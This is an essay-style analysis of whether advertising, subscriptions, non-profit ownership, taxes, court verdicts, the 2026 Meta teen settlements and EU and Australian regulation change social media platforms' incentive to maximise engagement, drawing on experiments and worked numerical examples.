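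If Meta were private and Mark Zuckerberg owned the same stake, lower engagement would make him just as much poorer. Advertising causes this loss because it ties profit to engagement, and any owner who wants money will mind. When the company is listed, the share price falls by the next morning to reflect years of lower profit, and everyone sees it. The listing also spreads the loss to employees who are paid in shares. At the end of 2025, Meta's employees were due to receive about 115 million shares, worth roughly $68 billion at the price in May 2026. A 7% fall would cost them nearly $5 billion, and some would leave for rivals.

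This extra pressure matters most when a change costs money at first and pays off later, because a listed company has to persuade its investors to wait. A private owner who believed in the change could wait a year without explaining the decision to anyone. Facebook persuaded its investors to wait in 2018, helped by rising advertising prices. A company without a controlling founder would find this harder, because investors who lost patience could replace its directors.

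Being publicly traded also puts some pressure on a company to accept less engagement. Meta has to publish its executives' pay, its shareholders' votes and the cost of its 2026 settlement with the states, whereas ByteDance, which is privately held, can keep most such information confidential. Investors who worry about lawsuits can also put safety proposals to a vote, even if the proposals are defeated.

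The critics therefore go too far in assuming that shareholders make it impossible for a company to accept less engagement. At Meta, shareholders couldn't stop Zuckerberg from doing so. They probably make it somewhat harder at companies without a controlling founder, but such a company would keep most of its incentive to maximise engagement if it were taken private and still sold advertisements.

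## Whether subscriptions or non-profit ownership would remove the incentive

A private owner who sells advertising still earns more from longer visits, so critics such as Tim Wu want other sources of funding. Users could pay for the service, or donors could support a non-profit one. In theory, a subscription company has less reason to show harmful but engaging content, at least if users judge the service correctly and network effects are weak. Experiments so far have tested only how much people mind the advertisements themselves.

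### Hiding the advertisements

*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) treats advertisements as a price that people pay in attention. Facebook users pay no money, but they have to scroll past advertisements to reach the posts they want, and the company can raise that price by adding more. To find out how people respond to it, the researchers recruited 1,810 American Facebook users in 2024 and had them install a browser extension, which only recorded what they did for the first six weeks.

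Advertisements made up 12.8% of the average participant's feed on Facebook, 11.4% on X and 8.7% on Reddit. Some people saw far more than others, and lasting differences between users accounted for two-thirds of the daily variation on Facebook. Those whose use seemed most sensitive to advertisements saw nearly two percentage points fewer. This is similar to how a shopkeeper who sets a separate price for each customer charges the most to those least likely to leave.

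The extension then hid most advertisements for one group and replaced them for another with advertisements that Facebook had chosen for other people. Each of these groups had its own comparison group.

| Change in daily Facebook use | After 6 weeks | After 19 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements hidden: time | +6% (could be chance) | +5% (could be chance) |
| Advertisements hidden: posts and comments seen | +9% (weak evidence) | +11% |
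| Untargeted advertisements: time | −5% (could be chance) | −13% |
| Untargeted advertisements: posts and comments seen | −6% (could be chance) | −13% |

Hiding cut the advertising share of what people saw by 82%, yet they stayed only about 40 seconds a day longer. Economists express such a response as an elasticity:

elasticity = % change in time / % change in ad load = 6 / −82 ≈ −0.07

Reducing the influence of a few very heavy users in the analysis made the increase in time statistically clearer and about twice as large, though still small.

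One reason is that advertisements take up only a small part of the time people spend on a visit. Before the change, people scrolled through about 116 items to see 100 posts and comments, and afterwards through about 102. If an advertisement takes as long to scroll past as a post, hiding 82% of advertisements reduces the time needed to see each post by only about 12%. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react to three times as many advertisements. The FTC (2025) told the court in its case against Meta that the company had tripled the number of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the United States without a material fall in use, but the FTC was trying to prove a monopoly and had a strong incentive to make that claim.

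The judge in that case refused to treat more advertisements as a higher price. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, he found that the advertisements had also become more relevant and attractive. The behaviour of the group with untargeted advertisements offers some support for his view. Advertisements made up the same share of what people in this group saw as before, but after 19 weeks they were using Facebook 13% less. People seem to put up with advertisements partly because Facebook picks ones that suit them.

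### Nine years without advertisements

The extension worked only on computers, and its users had all responded to an advertisement for the study. A much larger experiment avoids both problems. Since 2013 Facebook has kept advertisements out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users, who stay in that group for as long as they have an account. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53,083 people with and without ads in 13 countries in 2022. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month and told them that some of those who accepted would get the money.

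The median user wanted $31.95 to leave the ad-free version and $31.04 to leave the ordinary one. The true gap could plausibly be from $3.06 in favour of the ad-free version to $1.25 in favour of the ordinary one. Users who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than those who didn't.

People used the ad-free version more but didn't clearly value it more. The extra minutes may have been worth little, since people tend to stop scrolling at about the point where another minute isn't worth it. Some people may also like the advertisements. Advertisements seem to reduce use slightly, so removing them without changing anything else could make compulsive use slightly worse.

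Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta during the study, and Meta benefits from the finding that advertisements do users little harm. The prices people gave were also rough. Of the 381 people who said yes in the survey and later received a real offer by email, only 170 accepted and 113 stayed away for the month. Some may never have seen the email. Errors in the prices probably affected both groups alike, so they matter more for the $31 figure than for the difference between the groups. People who hated advertisements enough to quit Facebook would be missing from the survey, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that users with advertisements had, if anything, been members slightly longer.

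### Why the simulated subscription did no better

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used their results to simulate two other ways of paying for Facebook. In one, every user pays the same subscription and nobody sees advertisements. In the other, each user chooses between paying and seeing advertisements. The simulation includes network effects.

Advertising earned slightly more than subscriptions, though the difference could be due to chance. Advertising also left users better off. When users could choose between the two, about 17% paid, and neither profits nor users' overall gains changed much.

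An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 users, 80 would pay up to $2 a month for a platform and 20 would pay up to $12. All 100 would pay a $2 fee, which would bring in $200, but only 20 would pay a $12 fee, which would bring in $240, so the company charges $12. It could instead earn $2.40 per user from advertisements that annoy each user as much as losing 50 cents.

| | Subscription | Advertising |
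|---|---|---|
| Users | 20 | 100 |
| Company's revenue | $240 | $240 |
| Total gain to users | $0 | $350 |

The fee shuts out 80 people and leaves the other 20 with no net gain. Advertising keeps everyone, because people mind ads much less than paying. Advertising also did better in the simulation because Facebook can charge advertisers more for some users than for others, whereas every subscriber pays the same.

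Nobody in the experiment had to pay for Facebook, however, so its results don't show how people would respond to a fee. Participants were asked how much money they would want in return for leaving Facebook for four weeks. Based on an earlier survey, the researchers then assumed that participants would pay 5% of that amount to stay, so someone who wanted $100 would pay $5. If the right figure were 10%, subscription revenue would roughly double and a subscription would probably be the more profitable model. People who have always had Facebook free may say in a survey that they would pay almost nothing, yet pay if the free version disappeared.

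### What the experiments hold constant

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that advertising is efficient, but only "holding constant the quality of content on the platform". Three of the four also wrote the 2024 model in which advertising makes harmful but engaging content profitable, and the new results don't contradict it. Participants whose advertisements disappeared still got posts from a company that was earning money from everyone else's attention. Facebook even kept sending them as many advertisements as before, which the extension then hid. The nine-year experiment has the same limitation, since a company has no reason to redesign its feed for one user in 200.

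The experiments therefore measure how much the advertisements annoy people, while the model is about what the company chooses to show between the advertisements. Suppose that, in the example with 100 users, advertising also leads the company to keep people up late, which does each of them unnoticed harm equivalent to losing $4 a month. Their total gain of $350 becomes a loss of $50. The subscription is better for users once the unnoticed harm averages more than $3.50 each. Harm to people who don't use the platform would count in the same way.

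Researchers could join the two findings only by changing what the feed's designers are rewarded for. A platform could give two teams the same software and have each run it for a year in one of two sets of similar towns. One team would earn bonuses for advertising revenue and the other for subscription renewals, and each could change the ranking, autoplay and notifications as it liked. Everyone in the subscription towns would receive an allowance equal to the fee, which they could keep if they cancelled. Poorer users could then afford to stay, but the team would still have to persuade people to renew. Both teams would hide advertisements from a random half of their users. Researchers could then estimate the effect of advertisements by comparing the halves and the effect of the incentive by comparing the teams. Detecting a difference in well-being of 0.05 standard deviations would take at least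 6,400 people per group by the earlier rule of thumb, and probably many more, because people in the same town influence one another.

### What people get when they pay Meta

Meta has sold ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union since November 2023. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, describes them in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) mainly as a response to a new EU law that requires consent for some uses of personal data. Fortune (2024) reported a large price cut a year after the launch, and in September 2025 Meta announced a cheaper British version (*Facebook and Instagram to Offer Subscription for No Ads in the UK*, 2025). The ICO (2025), Britain's data regulator, said it had persuaded Meta to lower the British price to close to half the EU price.

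| Monthly fee for the first account | On the web | On a phone |
|---|---|---|
| EU, from November 2023 | €9.99 | €12.99 |
| EU, from November 2024 | €5.99 | €7.99 |
| UK, from autumn 2025 | £2.99 | £3.99 |

Few people seem to pay. Subscription Insider, a trade publication, called early take-up in Europe "modest" but gave no figure. The privacy group noyb (2023) cited industry figures in which more than 99% of people decline to pay to avoid tracking. PPC Land's *European websites achieve North Korean consent rates through payment barriers* reports that 99.9% accept tracking on European websites that offer this choice. Many of these sites are news sites that people visit briefly, so regular Facebook users might be more willing to pay, but the simulated figure of 17% still looks high.

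Subscribers get the same kind of feed as everyone else. Meta says that its services are personalised and that it does not use subscribers' data to show them advertisements. The Media Leader's *Meta launches subscription option to allow UK users to avoid ads* reports that subscribers still see creators' sponsored posts. Pandey's *EU Asks Meta To Alter Addictive Features On Instagram, Facebook* lists the features that European regulators consider addictive as autoplay, infinite scroll and highly personalised recommendations. These features are part of the service, not the advertisements.

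Meta has little reason to build a calmer feed for subscribers, because they are few and their activity still earns advertising money indirectly. For example, when a subscriber comments on her cousin's photograph, the cousin opens the app to reply and sees an advertisement.

People who pay for a subscription without advertisements do avoid harm from the advertisements themselves. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used fake videos or pictures of public figures to promote investments. Subscribers should see far fewer of these, but the people who can least afford to lose their savings may also be the least likely to pay.

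Selling a paid version can also give a company a reason to make the free one worse. Meta interrupts the browsing of EU users who choose less personalised advertisements with ad breaks. BEUC objects that Meta doesn't need to interrupt people just because it has less data about them. Meta may need the breaks to make up for lower advertising prices, but they also make its other options, including the paid version, more attractive.

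### Subscriptions that reward daily use

Some subscriptions sell extra features but don't remove advertisements. The Meta One plans, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, add AI features to paid versions of Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, according to Telecompaper's *Meta updates social media subscription offers with new One, professional plans*. In a poll of 455 adults for Forrester's *Premium Meta*, about 15% of Meta's users said they would probably buy a premium version, though far fewer people usually pay than say they will. Selling extra features doesn't weaken the incentive to seek engagement, because someone who rarely opens Instagram won't pay to improve it.

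X goes further by selling visibility. In 2025 its $8 Premium plan roughly halved the number of advertisements in the main feeds and made subscribers' replies more prominent, while full removal of advertisements cost $40 a month. Since late 2024 X has also paid creators according to how much subscribers engage with their posts. Subscription money therefore rewards the same behaviour that advertising money used to reward, and a creator who starts an argument among subscribers earns more.

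Even a service with no advertisements wants people to come back, because people cancel what they don't use. If a fixed share of subscribers cancels each month,

revenue per subscriber = monthly fee / share who cancel each month

The table uses invented figures for a $10 service. The last column shows what an ad-funded service would earn over the same period at half a cent a minute.

| Minutes a day | Share who cancel each month | Revenue from the fee | Revenue from advertising |
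|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8% | $125 | $28 |
| 30 | 5% | $200 | $90 |
| 60 | 4% | $250 | $225 |
| 120 | 4% | $250 | $450 |

A subscription company and an advertising company both want to turn a 15-minute user into an hour-a-day user. The subscription company gains nothing from a second hour and has to pay for the extra computing, while the advertising company doubles its revenue from that user. Subscriptions thus weaken the incentive most for the heaviest users, who are probably the people critics worry about most. But a subscription company may not know when extra use stops benefiting it, and may keep pursuing more.

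Netflix seems to have optimised for engagement even when it was funded by subscriptions. In 2017, when it sold no advertising but already used autoplay, its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said it competed with sleep. In 2024 it told shareholders that time spent was its best measure of customer satisfaction. Duolingo, the language-learning app, earns most of its revenue from subscriptions and is famous for its insistent reminders and "streaks", which count consecutive days of practice. Most of its users don't pay, so it has to keep them coming back until some of them do. A daily habit probably helps people learn a language, but the same techniques would work just as well for an app that didn't benefit its users.

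WhatsApp once had a milder version of this incentive. According to TechRepublic, co-founder Brian Acton testified in the FTC's case that, before Facebook bought WhatsApp, the company was exploring a fee of $1 a year and had no plans to carry ads or become a social network. That fee would have brought in as much from a user who sent one message a week as from one who sent a hundred a day. But WhatsApp was much cheaper to run than Facebook, because it carried private messages and had no public feed to rank or moderate.

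### Mastodon and Bluesky

Mastodon comes closest to a social network with no financial reason to hold attention. A non-profit develops the software with donations and grants, and volunteers and organisations run thousands of connected servers, often with money from their users. The feed is chronological and has no advertisements. For years Mastodon's developers left out quote posts, which let people repost something with a comment, because they expected the feature to be used for mockery. When they added it in 2025, they let users decide who could quote their posts. An ad-funded company would have found it harder to leave out such an engaging feature for so long.

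Fewer than a million people a month were using Mastodon in late 2025, compared with the 3.6 billion who use Meta's apps every day. Donations also pay for little moderation, so a network that doesn't profit from harmful content can still fail to remove it. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University searched some of the most popular servers and found 112 known images of child sexual abuse in two days.

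Bluesky has investors, but it is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. If they openly put users first, they would have more legal protection than Meta's directors would. Users can't enforce the purpose, however, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it. Bluesky had about 40 million registered accounts by the end of 2025, many of them inactive. In 2024 it announced plans for a subscription with extras such as better video, and promised not to give subscribers' posts more prominence. The investors whose money has sustained it will eventually want a return, and a public-benefit corporation may legally sell advertisements to provide one.

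Both networks still have the problems that come from people following and reposting one another. As described earlier, followers on Bluesky became more concentrated on a few accounts as the network grew. It is unknown whether people on these networks are calmer or happier than similar people on X, because users chose to join and nobody has randomly assigned people to these networks or X.

A non-profit could also own a platform that sells advertisements. In 2025 Meta's costs were about $118 billion and its revenue $201 billion, so an owner who needed no profit could lose up to 41% of revenue and still break even. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, users saw 27% fewer advertisements, a drop that this margin would more than cover. The managers would still have more to spend if people stayed longer, so the incentive would remain, but they could afford to resist it. Nobody has tried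 this with a platform of that size, and it seems unlikely that anyone would buy Meta from its shareholders without expecting a profit.

### Which harms would shrink, and who would lose access

Scams and misleading advertisements would almost disappear from a platform that carried no advertising, though creators could still promote bad products in their posts. A company that relied entirely on a flat fee would also have less reason to keep its heaviest users awake. It would probably show less hostile content too, but the evidence for this is only theoretical, and network effects weaken the theory. Users would probably still compare themselves unfavourably with others, since Facebook apparently made college students feel worse before it had a ranked feed. None of this applies to a paid version offered alongside a free one, because the company would still design its feed for the majority who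 see advertisements.

Making everyone pay would remove the advertising incentive, but it would be expensive for users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in early 2022 Facebook earned about $16 a month from each user in the United States and Canada, $5 from each European and $3 from the average user worldwide. Replacing the North American revenue would require a fee of about $193 a year from every user there, and more if some refused to pay. In Britain, even Meta's discounted subscription costs £84 a year for someone who subscribes on a phone and has one Facebook and one Instagram account. Poorer users avoid this cost when advertising funds the service, because advertisers pay most to reach people with money to spend.

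People who couldn't afford the fee might be no less happy without the platform, since those who left Facebook in the 2020 experiment felt slightly better on average. But the participants had agreed to leave and were paid for it. Someone who leaves because of the price does so while her better-off friends stay, and the average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed. She might also lose the group where neighbours pass on second-hand clothes, or the page through which she finds customers, and her friends would no longer be able to reach her there.

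## Whether courts, regulators and taxes can change the incentive

Governments can weaken the incentive that advertising creates without abolishing advertising. They can make harmful engagement cost a company more than it earns, or ban the features that produce it. In 2026 courts and regulators tried both, mostly on behalf of teenagers. But the size of a penalty doesn't reliably predict its effect, because a company can pay billions and still earn more from its old feed than from a safer one.

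### Fines, taxes and the choice of feed

Let *x* be the design of the feed, *R(x)* the advertising revenue it brings in, and *C* the company's costs. Suppose a court makes the company pay *F* for what it did in the past, or a government taxes its advertising revenue at a rate *t*:

profit after a payment for the past = R(x) − C − F

profit after a tax on advertising revenue = (1 − t)R(x) − C

The company owes *F* no matter what it does next, so the payment doesn't change which feed is most profitable. The tax takes the same share of revenue from every feed, so it doesn't change that either if all feeds cost the same to run.

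Liability for future harm is different because the company can reduce it by choosing a gentler feed. A ban rules out some designs. The table applies these policies to the two invented feeds from an earlier section, which earned 30 and 37.5 cents per user a day. The last row adds a charge of 0.6 cents for every minute a user spends beyond the first hour.

| Policy | Clean feed earns | Harsher feed earns | Company picks |
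|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 37.5 | Harsher |
| Payment for the past, worth 5 cents | 25 | 32.5 | Harsher |
| 50% tax on advertising revenue | 15 | 18.75 | Harsher |
| Expected liability of 10 cents for the harsher feed | 30 | 27.5 | Clean |
| Charge on minutes beyond 60 | 30 | 28.5 | Clean |

An expected liability of 10 cents a day per user would arise if one user in 10,000 won $365,000 from the company each year. If only one in 20,000 won, the liability would be 5 cents and the company would keep the harsher feed. The charge on minutes needs no lawsuits, but it would also penalise a platform for time that users were glad to spend, such as watching a long lecture.

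Costs depend partly on the feed, so a revenue tax would change some decisions. Suppose better recommendation software costs 6 cents per user and brings in 7.5 cents of advertising. With a 50% tax, the company would keep only 3.75 cents of that, so it wouldn't buy the software. It also wouldn't pay 2 cents per user for moderators who preserve 3 cents of advertising by reassuring nervous advertisers. A revenue tax discourages spending on anything that raises advertising revenue, whether or not it is good for users.

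### Taxing advertising to make subscriptions pay

The economists who favour such taxes mainly want to change what companies sell. Paul Romer, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, proposed a tax on revenue from targeted digital advertising in a 2019 article for The New York Times. Companies could avoid it by charging their users. The rate would rise with revenue, so a large company would pay less tax if it split up.

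Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the model of misleading advertisements described earlier, and Simon Johnson made a simpler proposal in 2024, a flat 50% tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. They argue that the advertising business model rewards platforms for collecting data and provoking emotions, and that a high tax would give companies with other business models room to compete.

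If *S* is what the company could earn from subscriptions, it will switch when

S > (1 − t)R

Suppose a subscription would bring in only 20 cents for each existing user of the harsher feed, because most of them would leave. The company would then keep selling advertisements unless the tax on them passed about 47%. A lower tax would raise money without changing the company's choice. Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising in 2021 with a top rate of 10%, which would leave this company with 33.75 cents per user from advertising, still more than it would get from subscriptions.

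If every country had adopted a 50% tax, Meta would have owed roughly $98 billion for 2025, more than its operating profit. The company would have had to charge users, raise its prices to advertisers or cut costs, perhaps including moderation.

The case for the tax is therefore no stronger than the case for subscriptions. If Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' simulation of Facebook is right, forcing a switch to subscriptions would leave users worse off unless it also improved the feed, and nobody has shown that it would. A more modest justification for the tax is that it could raise money for things like the school counsellors Candice Odgers wants.

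### Verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Liability has so far come mainly from American juries. On 25 March 2026, at the end of the Los Angeles trial in which Mark Zuckerberg testified, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta alone makes that much revenue in about 15 minutes, but the award matters because other cases are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, damages would total $12 billion. An appeal could still overturn the verdict, and other juries may award less.

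These damages also compensate for past harm. They affect the design of today's feed only if the company expects today's users to sue over it and thinks a less harmful feed would lead to fewer or smaller awards. A verdict against an entire product gives the company less guidance on what to change than a verdict against a specific feature.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta after finding that it broke the state's consumer law 75,000 times, which works out to $5,000 per violation. The penalty later worried Meta's shareholders. In August a court there ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm, and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month. That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could use the apps for six hours a day during half the month.

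The two New Mexico sums total about $440 per resident. The same rate across the whole country would total roughly $150 billion, so Meta had good reason to avoid losing to the other states one by one.

### What Meta agreed to do for teenagers

The other states' trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Eight days later Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the main agreement within hours (Michigan Public, 2026). The agreement's terms are part of a court judgment, so the states can go back to court if Meta breaks them.

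California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main limits for users under 18:

- They can use Facebook and Instagram for two hours a day in total.
- They can't use the apps between midnight and 6 a.m.
- They get no push notifications between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. during the school year.
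- They can't see counts of likes or use filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- They can choose a feed that isn't personalised.

Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. Messages are exempt from both, and notifications about messages still arrive during school hours. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. The time limit and night block last five years, and most other terms last ten.

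The time limits have no track record yet. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce them, and until late December 2026 to introduce the interruptions and the optional feed.

The two-hour limit changes Meta's incentive directly. Meta no longer earns anything from a teenager's third hour, so it has no reason to make her want one. But it still gains by getting a teenager who would stay for 40 minutes to stay for two hours, and it can earn more from those two hours by showing more advertisements.

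A teenager who has used up her two hours on Reels may also go on to watch a 25-minute video, because the limit excludes videos of at least 22 minutes. The drafters expected this and barred Meta from suggesting long videos or messaging to someone who has just reached the limit, and from padding short clips to reach 22 minutes. But PPC Land points out that Meta now has a reason to attract teenagers to longer videos in the first place.

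The agreement does little about ranking. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the teenagers turn the reminders off. Engagement-based ranking stays on unless a teenager or her parent accepts the offer, and autoplay stays on unless one of them switches it off. Meta's own test with like counts showed that a default can change far more people's experience than an option can. The states had made a similar complaint before the settlement, when they accused Adam Mosseri of publicly praising Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders even though few teenagers used them.

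In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, lists infinite scroll among the features that the settlement leaves unchanged. No term requires the feed to end, although the interruptions give a teenager a moment to leave, much as Kleinberg and colleagues suggested, and the chronological feed will run out of new posts sooner than one that can draw on posts from strangers.

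An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, staff and internal documents, and will report to a committee of attorneys general each year for five years. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor will publish only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the public probably won't see the data, because the states must apparently keep the full reports confidential.

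The audit also mainly checks whether Meta has carried out the terms, and Meta could do that without teenagers sleeping any better. Arturo Béjar, the Instagram whistleblower, wants independent measurements of the harm itself. Researchers could start by comparing teenagers in the participating states with those in Florida, which hadn't joined when the agreement took effect. One large state is a weak comparison group, but the method would be similar to the one used to study Facebook's arrival at colleges.

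### How much Meta pays

Officials and newspapers have put the settlement at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion, depending on what they include. PPC Land worked through the payment schedules attached to the main agreement, which covers 51 states and territories.

| Payment | Guaranteed | Depends on rivals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten instalments to the states | $11.66 billion | $5.02 billion | $16.68 billion |
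| Separate complaints about shared user data | $0.46 billion | None | $0.46 billion |
| The states' legal costs | $0.08 billion | None | $0.08 billion |
| Total | $12.19 billion | $5.02 billion | $17.21 billion |

The $17.1 billion in several states' announcements excludes legal costs. Texas made its own deal with the same two-hour limit (The Texas Tribune, 2026). JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts that deal at more than $1 billion, which brings the overall total to at least $18.2 billion. Meta (2026) gives a rounded total of "approximately $18 billion", including Texas. The $18.6 billion in the first section is consistent with this if Texas could receive about $1.4 billion.

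The guaranteed instalments come to $1.17 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta earned that much in less than two days in the second quarter of 2026. If it has to pay the full $18 billion, it would pay an average of $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of its 2025 revenue. A gentler feed that reduced revenue by 3% would cost Meta five times as much as the guaranteed instalments.

Meta will go on paying the guaranteed money until 2035, but it owes the same amount whether its feed gets better or worse, so in the algebra above the money is a payment for the past. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) makes the related complaint that the agreement changes features but not the business of selling young people's attention. That is right about the payments, but it understates the effect of the time limit, which stops Meta from selling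 some of that attention.

### Paying states to bind TikTok, YouTube and Snap

Meta pays the remaining $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap all accept equivalent time limits, age checks and audits, either in settlements of their own, under a new law or voluntarily. Rivals with annual profits above $10 billion must also pay the states at least as much as Meta's conditional share. This excuses Snap, whose annual profit has never come close to the threshold. If the conditions for a state aren't met within ten years, Meta keeps that state's share.

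Once the three rivals accept the limits, Meta's own become stricter:

| | Now | If all three rivals accept equivalent limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across both apps | One hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both | Five years | Ten years |

A teenager who spends two hours a day on Instagram and none on Facebook would lose an hour, while one who splits the two hours equally between the apps would lose nothing.

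Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join, arguing that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". If they did join, it would cost Meta $500 million a year and tighten its own limits. But that sum is only a quarter of one per cent of its revenue, and, as the earlier payoff tables showed, Meta gains if its rivals are restrained too. The diversion experiments suggest that Meta exaggerates how much time would move to another platform, though the participants were adults. The definition of a rival also leaves out video games and AI chatbots, where some of the time could go.

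According to Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, TikTok settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it. Some of its promised design changes use the same wording as Meta's. That alone doesn't release Meta's conditional money, even in Alabama, because YouTube and Snap would have to be bound there too. TikTok was still fighting other states. Massachusetts had a case pending against it in August, and ComplexDiscovery, a publication about legal data, expected Texas to take it to trial in the autumn.

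Keller objects to the arrangement itself. She has found no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. An attorney general who might think a different rule would be better for children now has a financial reason to insist on Meta's. If a state gives one of the three rivals easier terms than Meta's on time limits, age checks or audits, it must give Meta the same terms.

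The arrangement still has advantages. It gives the states a reason to pursue the companies that haven't settled, and a common limit would stop a platform from attracting teenagers by being the only one they can use after midnight. Congress could achieve both without taking money from Meta, but it would have to agree on a law.

### Europe's cases against addictive design

The European Commission can act without persuading a jury that a particular person was harmed. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess the risks their design creates and reduce them. In February 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok had failed to do this for infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to switch off infinite scroll over time and introduce effective breaks. In July it reached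 a similar view of Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four features. It issued further preliminary findings against TikTok in November.

After preliminary findings, the companies can see the evidence, reply and offer changes, and the Commission can fine them only in a final decision. Its case against X over blue ticks and transparency took 17 months from preliminary findings to a €120 million fine in December 2025. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's design would come in mid-2027 and one on Meta's at the end of that year.

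The largest possible fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For Meta that would be about $12 billion, nearly as much as the guaranteed American payments, and due at once instead of over nine years. But a company could treat a single fine for past conduct as the cost of several profitable years. The law's daily penalties are a better tool for changing a feed. If a company ignores a final decision, the Commission can charge up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay. At the maximum rate, keeping a feature that raises revenue by 3% would lose the company money.

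The Commission's approach also covers personalised recommendations, which the American settlement left out, but it would be harder to enforce. An auditor can easily check whether an app shuts at midnight, while a company and a regulator can argue for years about whether a recommendation system is too personalised.

### Australia's minimum age

Since December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms that don't can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty.

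Meta disclosed in August 2026 that it had removed access to 756,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. PPC Land says the figure covers seven months. So the law has made Meta act on a large scale, but the number of children affected must be smaller than 756,000, since one child can have accounts on both Instagram and Facebook, and some will have opened new ones. The figure also doesn't show whether those children sleep more or feel better.

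The best argument for an age limit comes from the research on collective traps, in which students wanted to be paid to quit TikTok on their own but would have paid to have everyone quit. A law can take a whole class off a platform at once, which no parent can do. This works only if most of the class leaves. If half stay on by lying about their age, the children who obey the law could end up worse off than before. A 14-year-old who passes for 18 also gets an adult's feed, without the protections of a teenager's account.

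An age limit does not change the feed for anyone old enough to use it. The company loses the revenue from younger children, but its most profitable design for a 17-year-old stays the same.

### Free speech

In the United States, the main legal objection is that these rules restrict speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to forbid people to say, read or publish things, and it protects children too. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. A two-hour limit on Instagram, for example, also limits how long a 17-year-old can read about an election there.

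*Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that favours free markets, reviews the agreement. In an earlier commentary, AEI listed the criticism that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute imposed them, so "the government could never legislate" them. On this view, the states used the threat of a ruinous trial to get what their legislatures couldn't enact. AEI also mentions the charge of "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta helped write rules for the whole industry.

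Defenders can reply that Meta had excellent lawyers when it agreed to the terms, and that companies often give up rights to settle a case. That answers the objection for Meta but not for teenagers, who weren't party to the deal. A better reply is that the time limit and night block apply whatever a post says. Courts usually allow such rules more readily than rules aimed at particular messages, though the government must still show that they don't restrict much more speech than necessary.

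Ranking is harder to regulate, as Mike Masnick's argument about content and design suggested. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of posts as expression when the platform applies its own standards. It expressly left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, which nearly describes pure engagement-based ranking. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled in a California case that minors' algorithmic feeds aren't protected speech. If higher courts agree, legislatures could regulate ranking for engagement more freely than ranking for quality, because quality ratings express a company's judgement about what is worth reading.

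Section 230, the law that protects websites from lawsuits over their users' posts, has also become a weaker defence. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that the law doesn't automatically protect companies from claims about the design of their own products, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026).

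### Checking everyone's age

Privacy campaigners object that Meta can't identify teenagers without also checking adults' ages. Within a year of the settlement, Meta must apply at least one method of estimating or verifying age to every user in the participating states. If it hasn't assessed a new user within 14 days, it will treat them as a teenager, whatever age they give.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says that users won't have to submit government identification. Meta must delete data it collects only for age checks once it no longer needs them. However, ComplexDiscovery notes that this rule doesn't cover the age a user gives or the result of the check, so Meta can keep a record of who it thinks is a teenager. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the American privacy group EPIC also calls for action on the underlying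 data practices, which the settlement mostly doesn't address.

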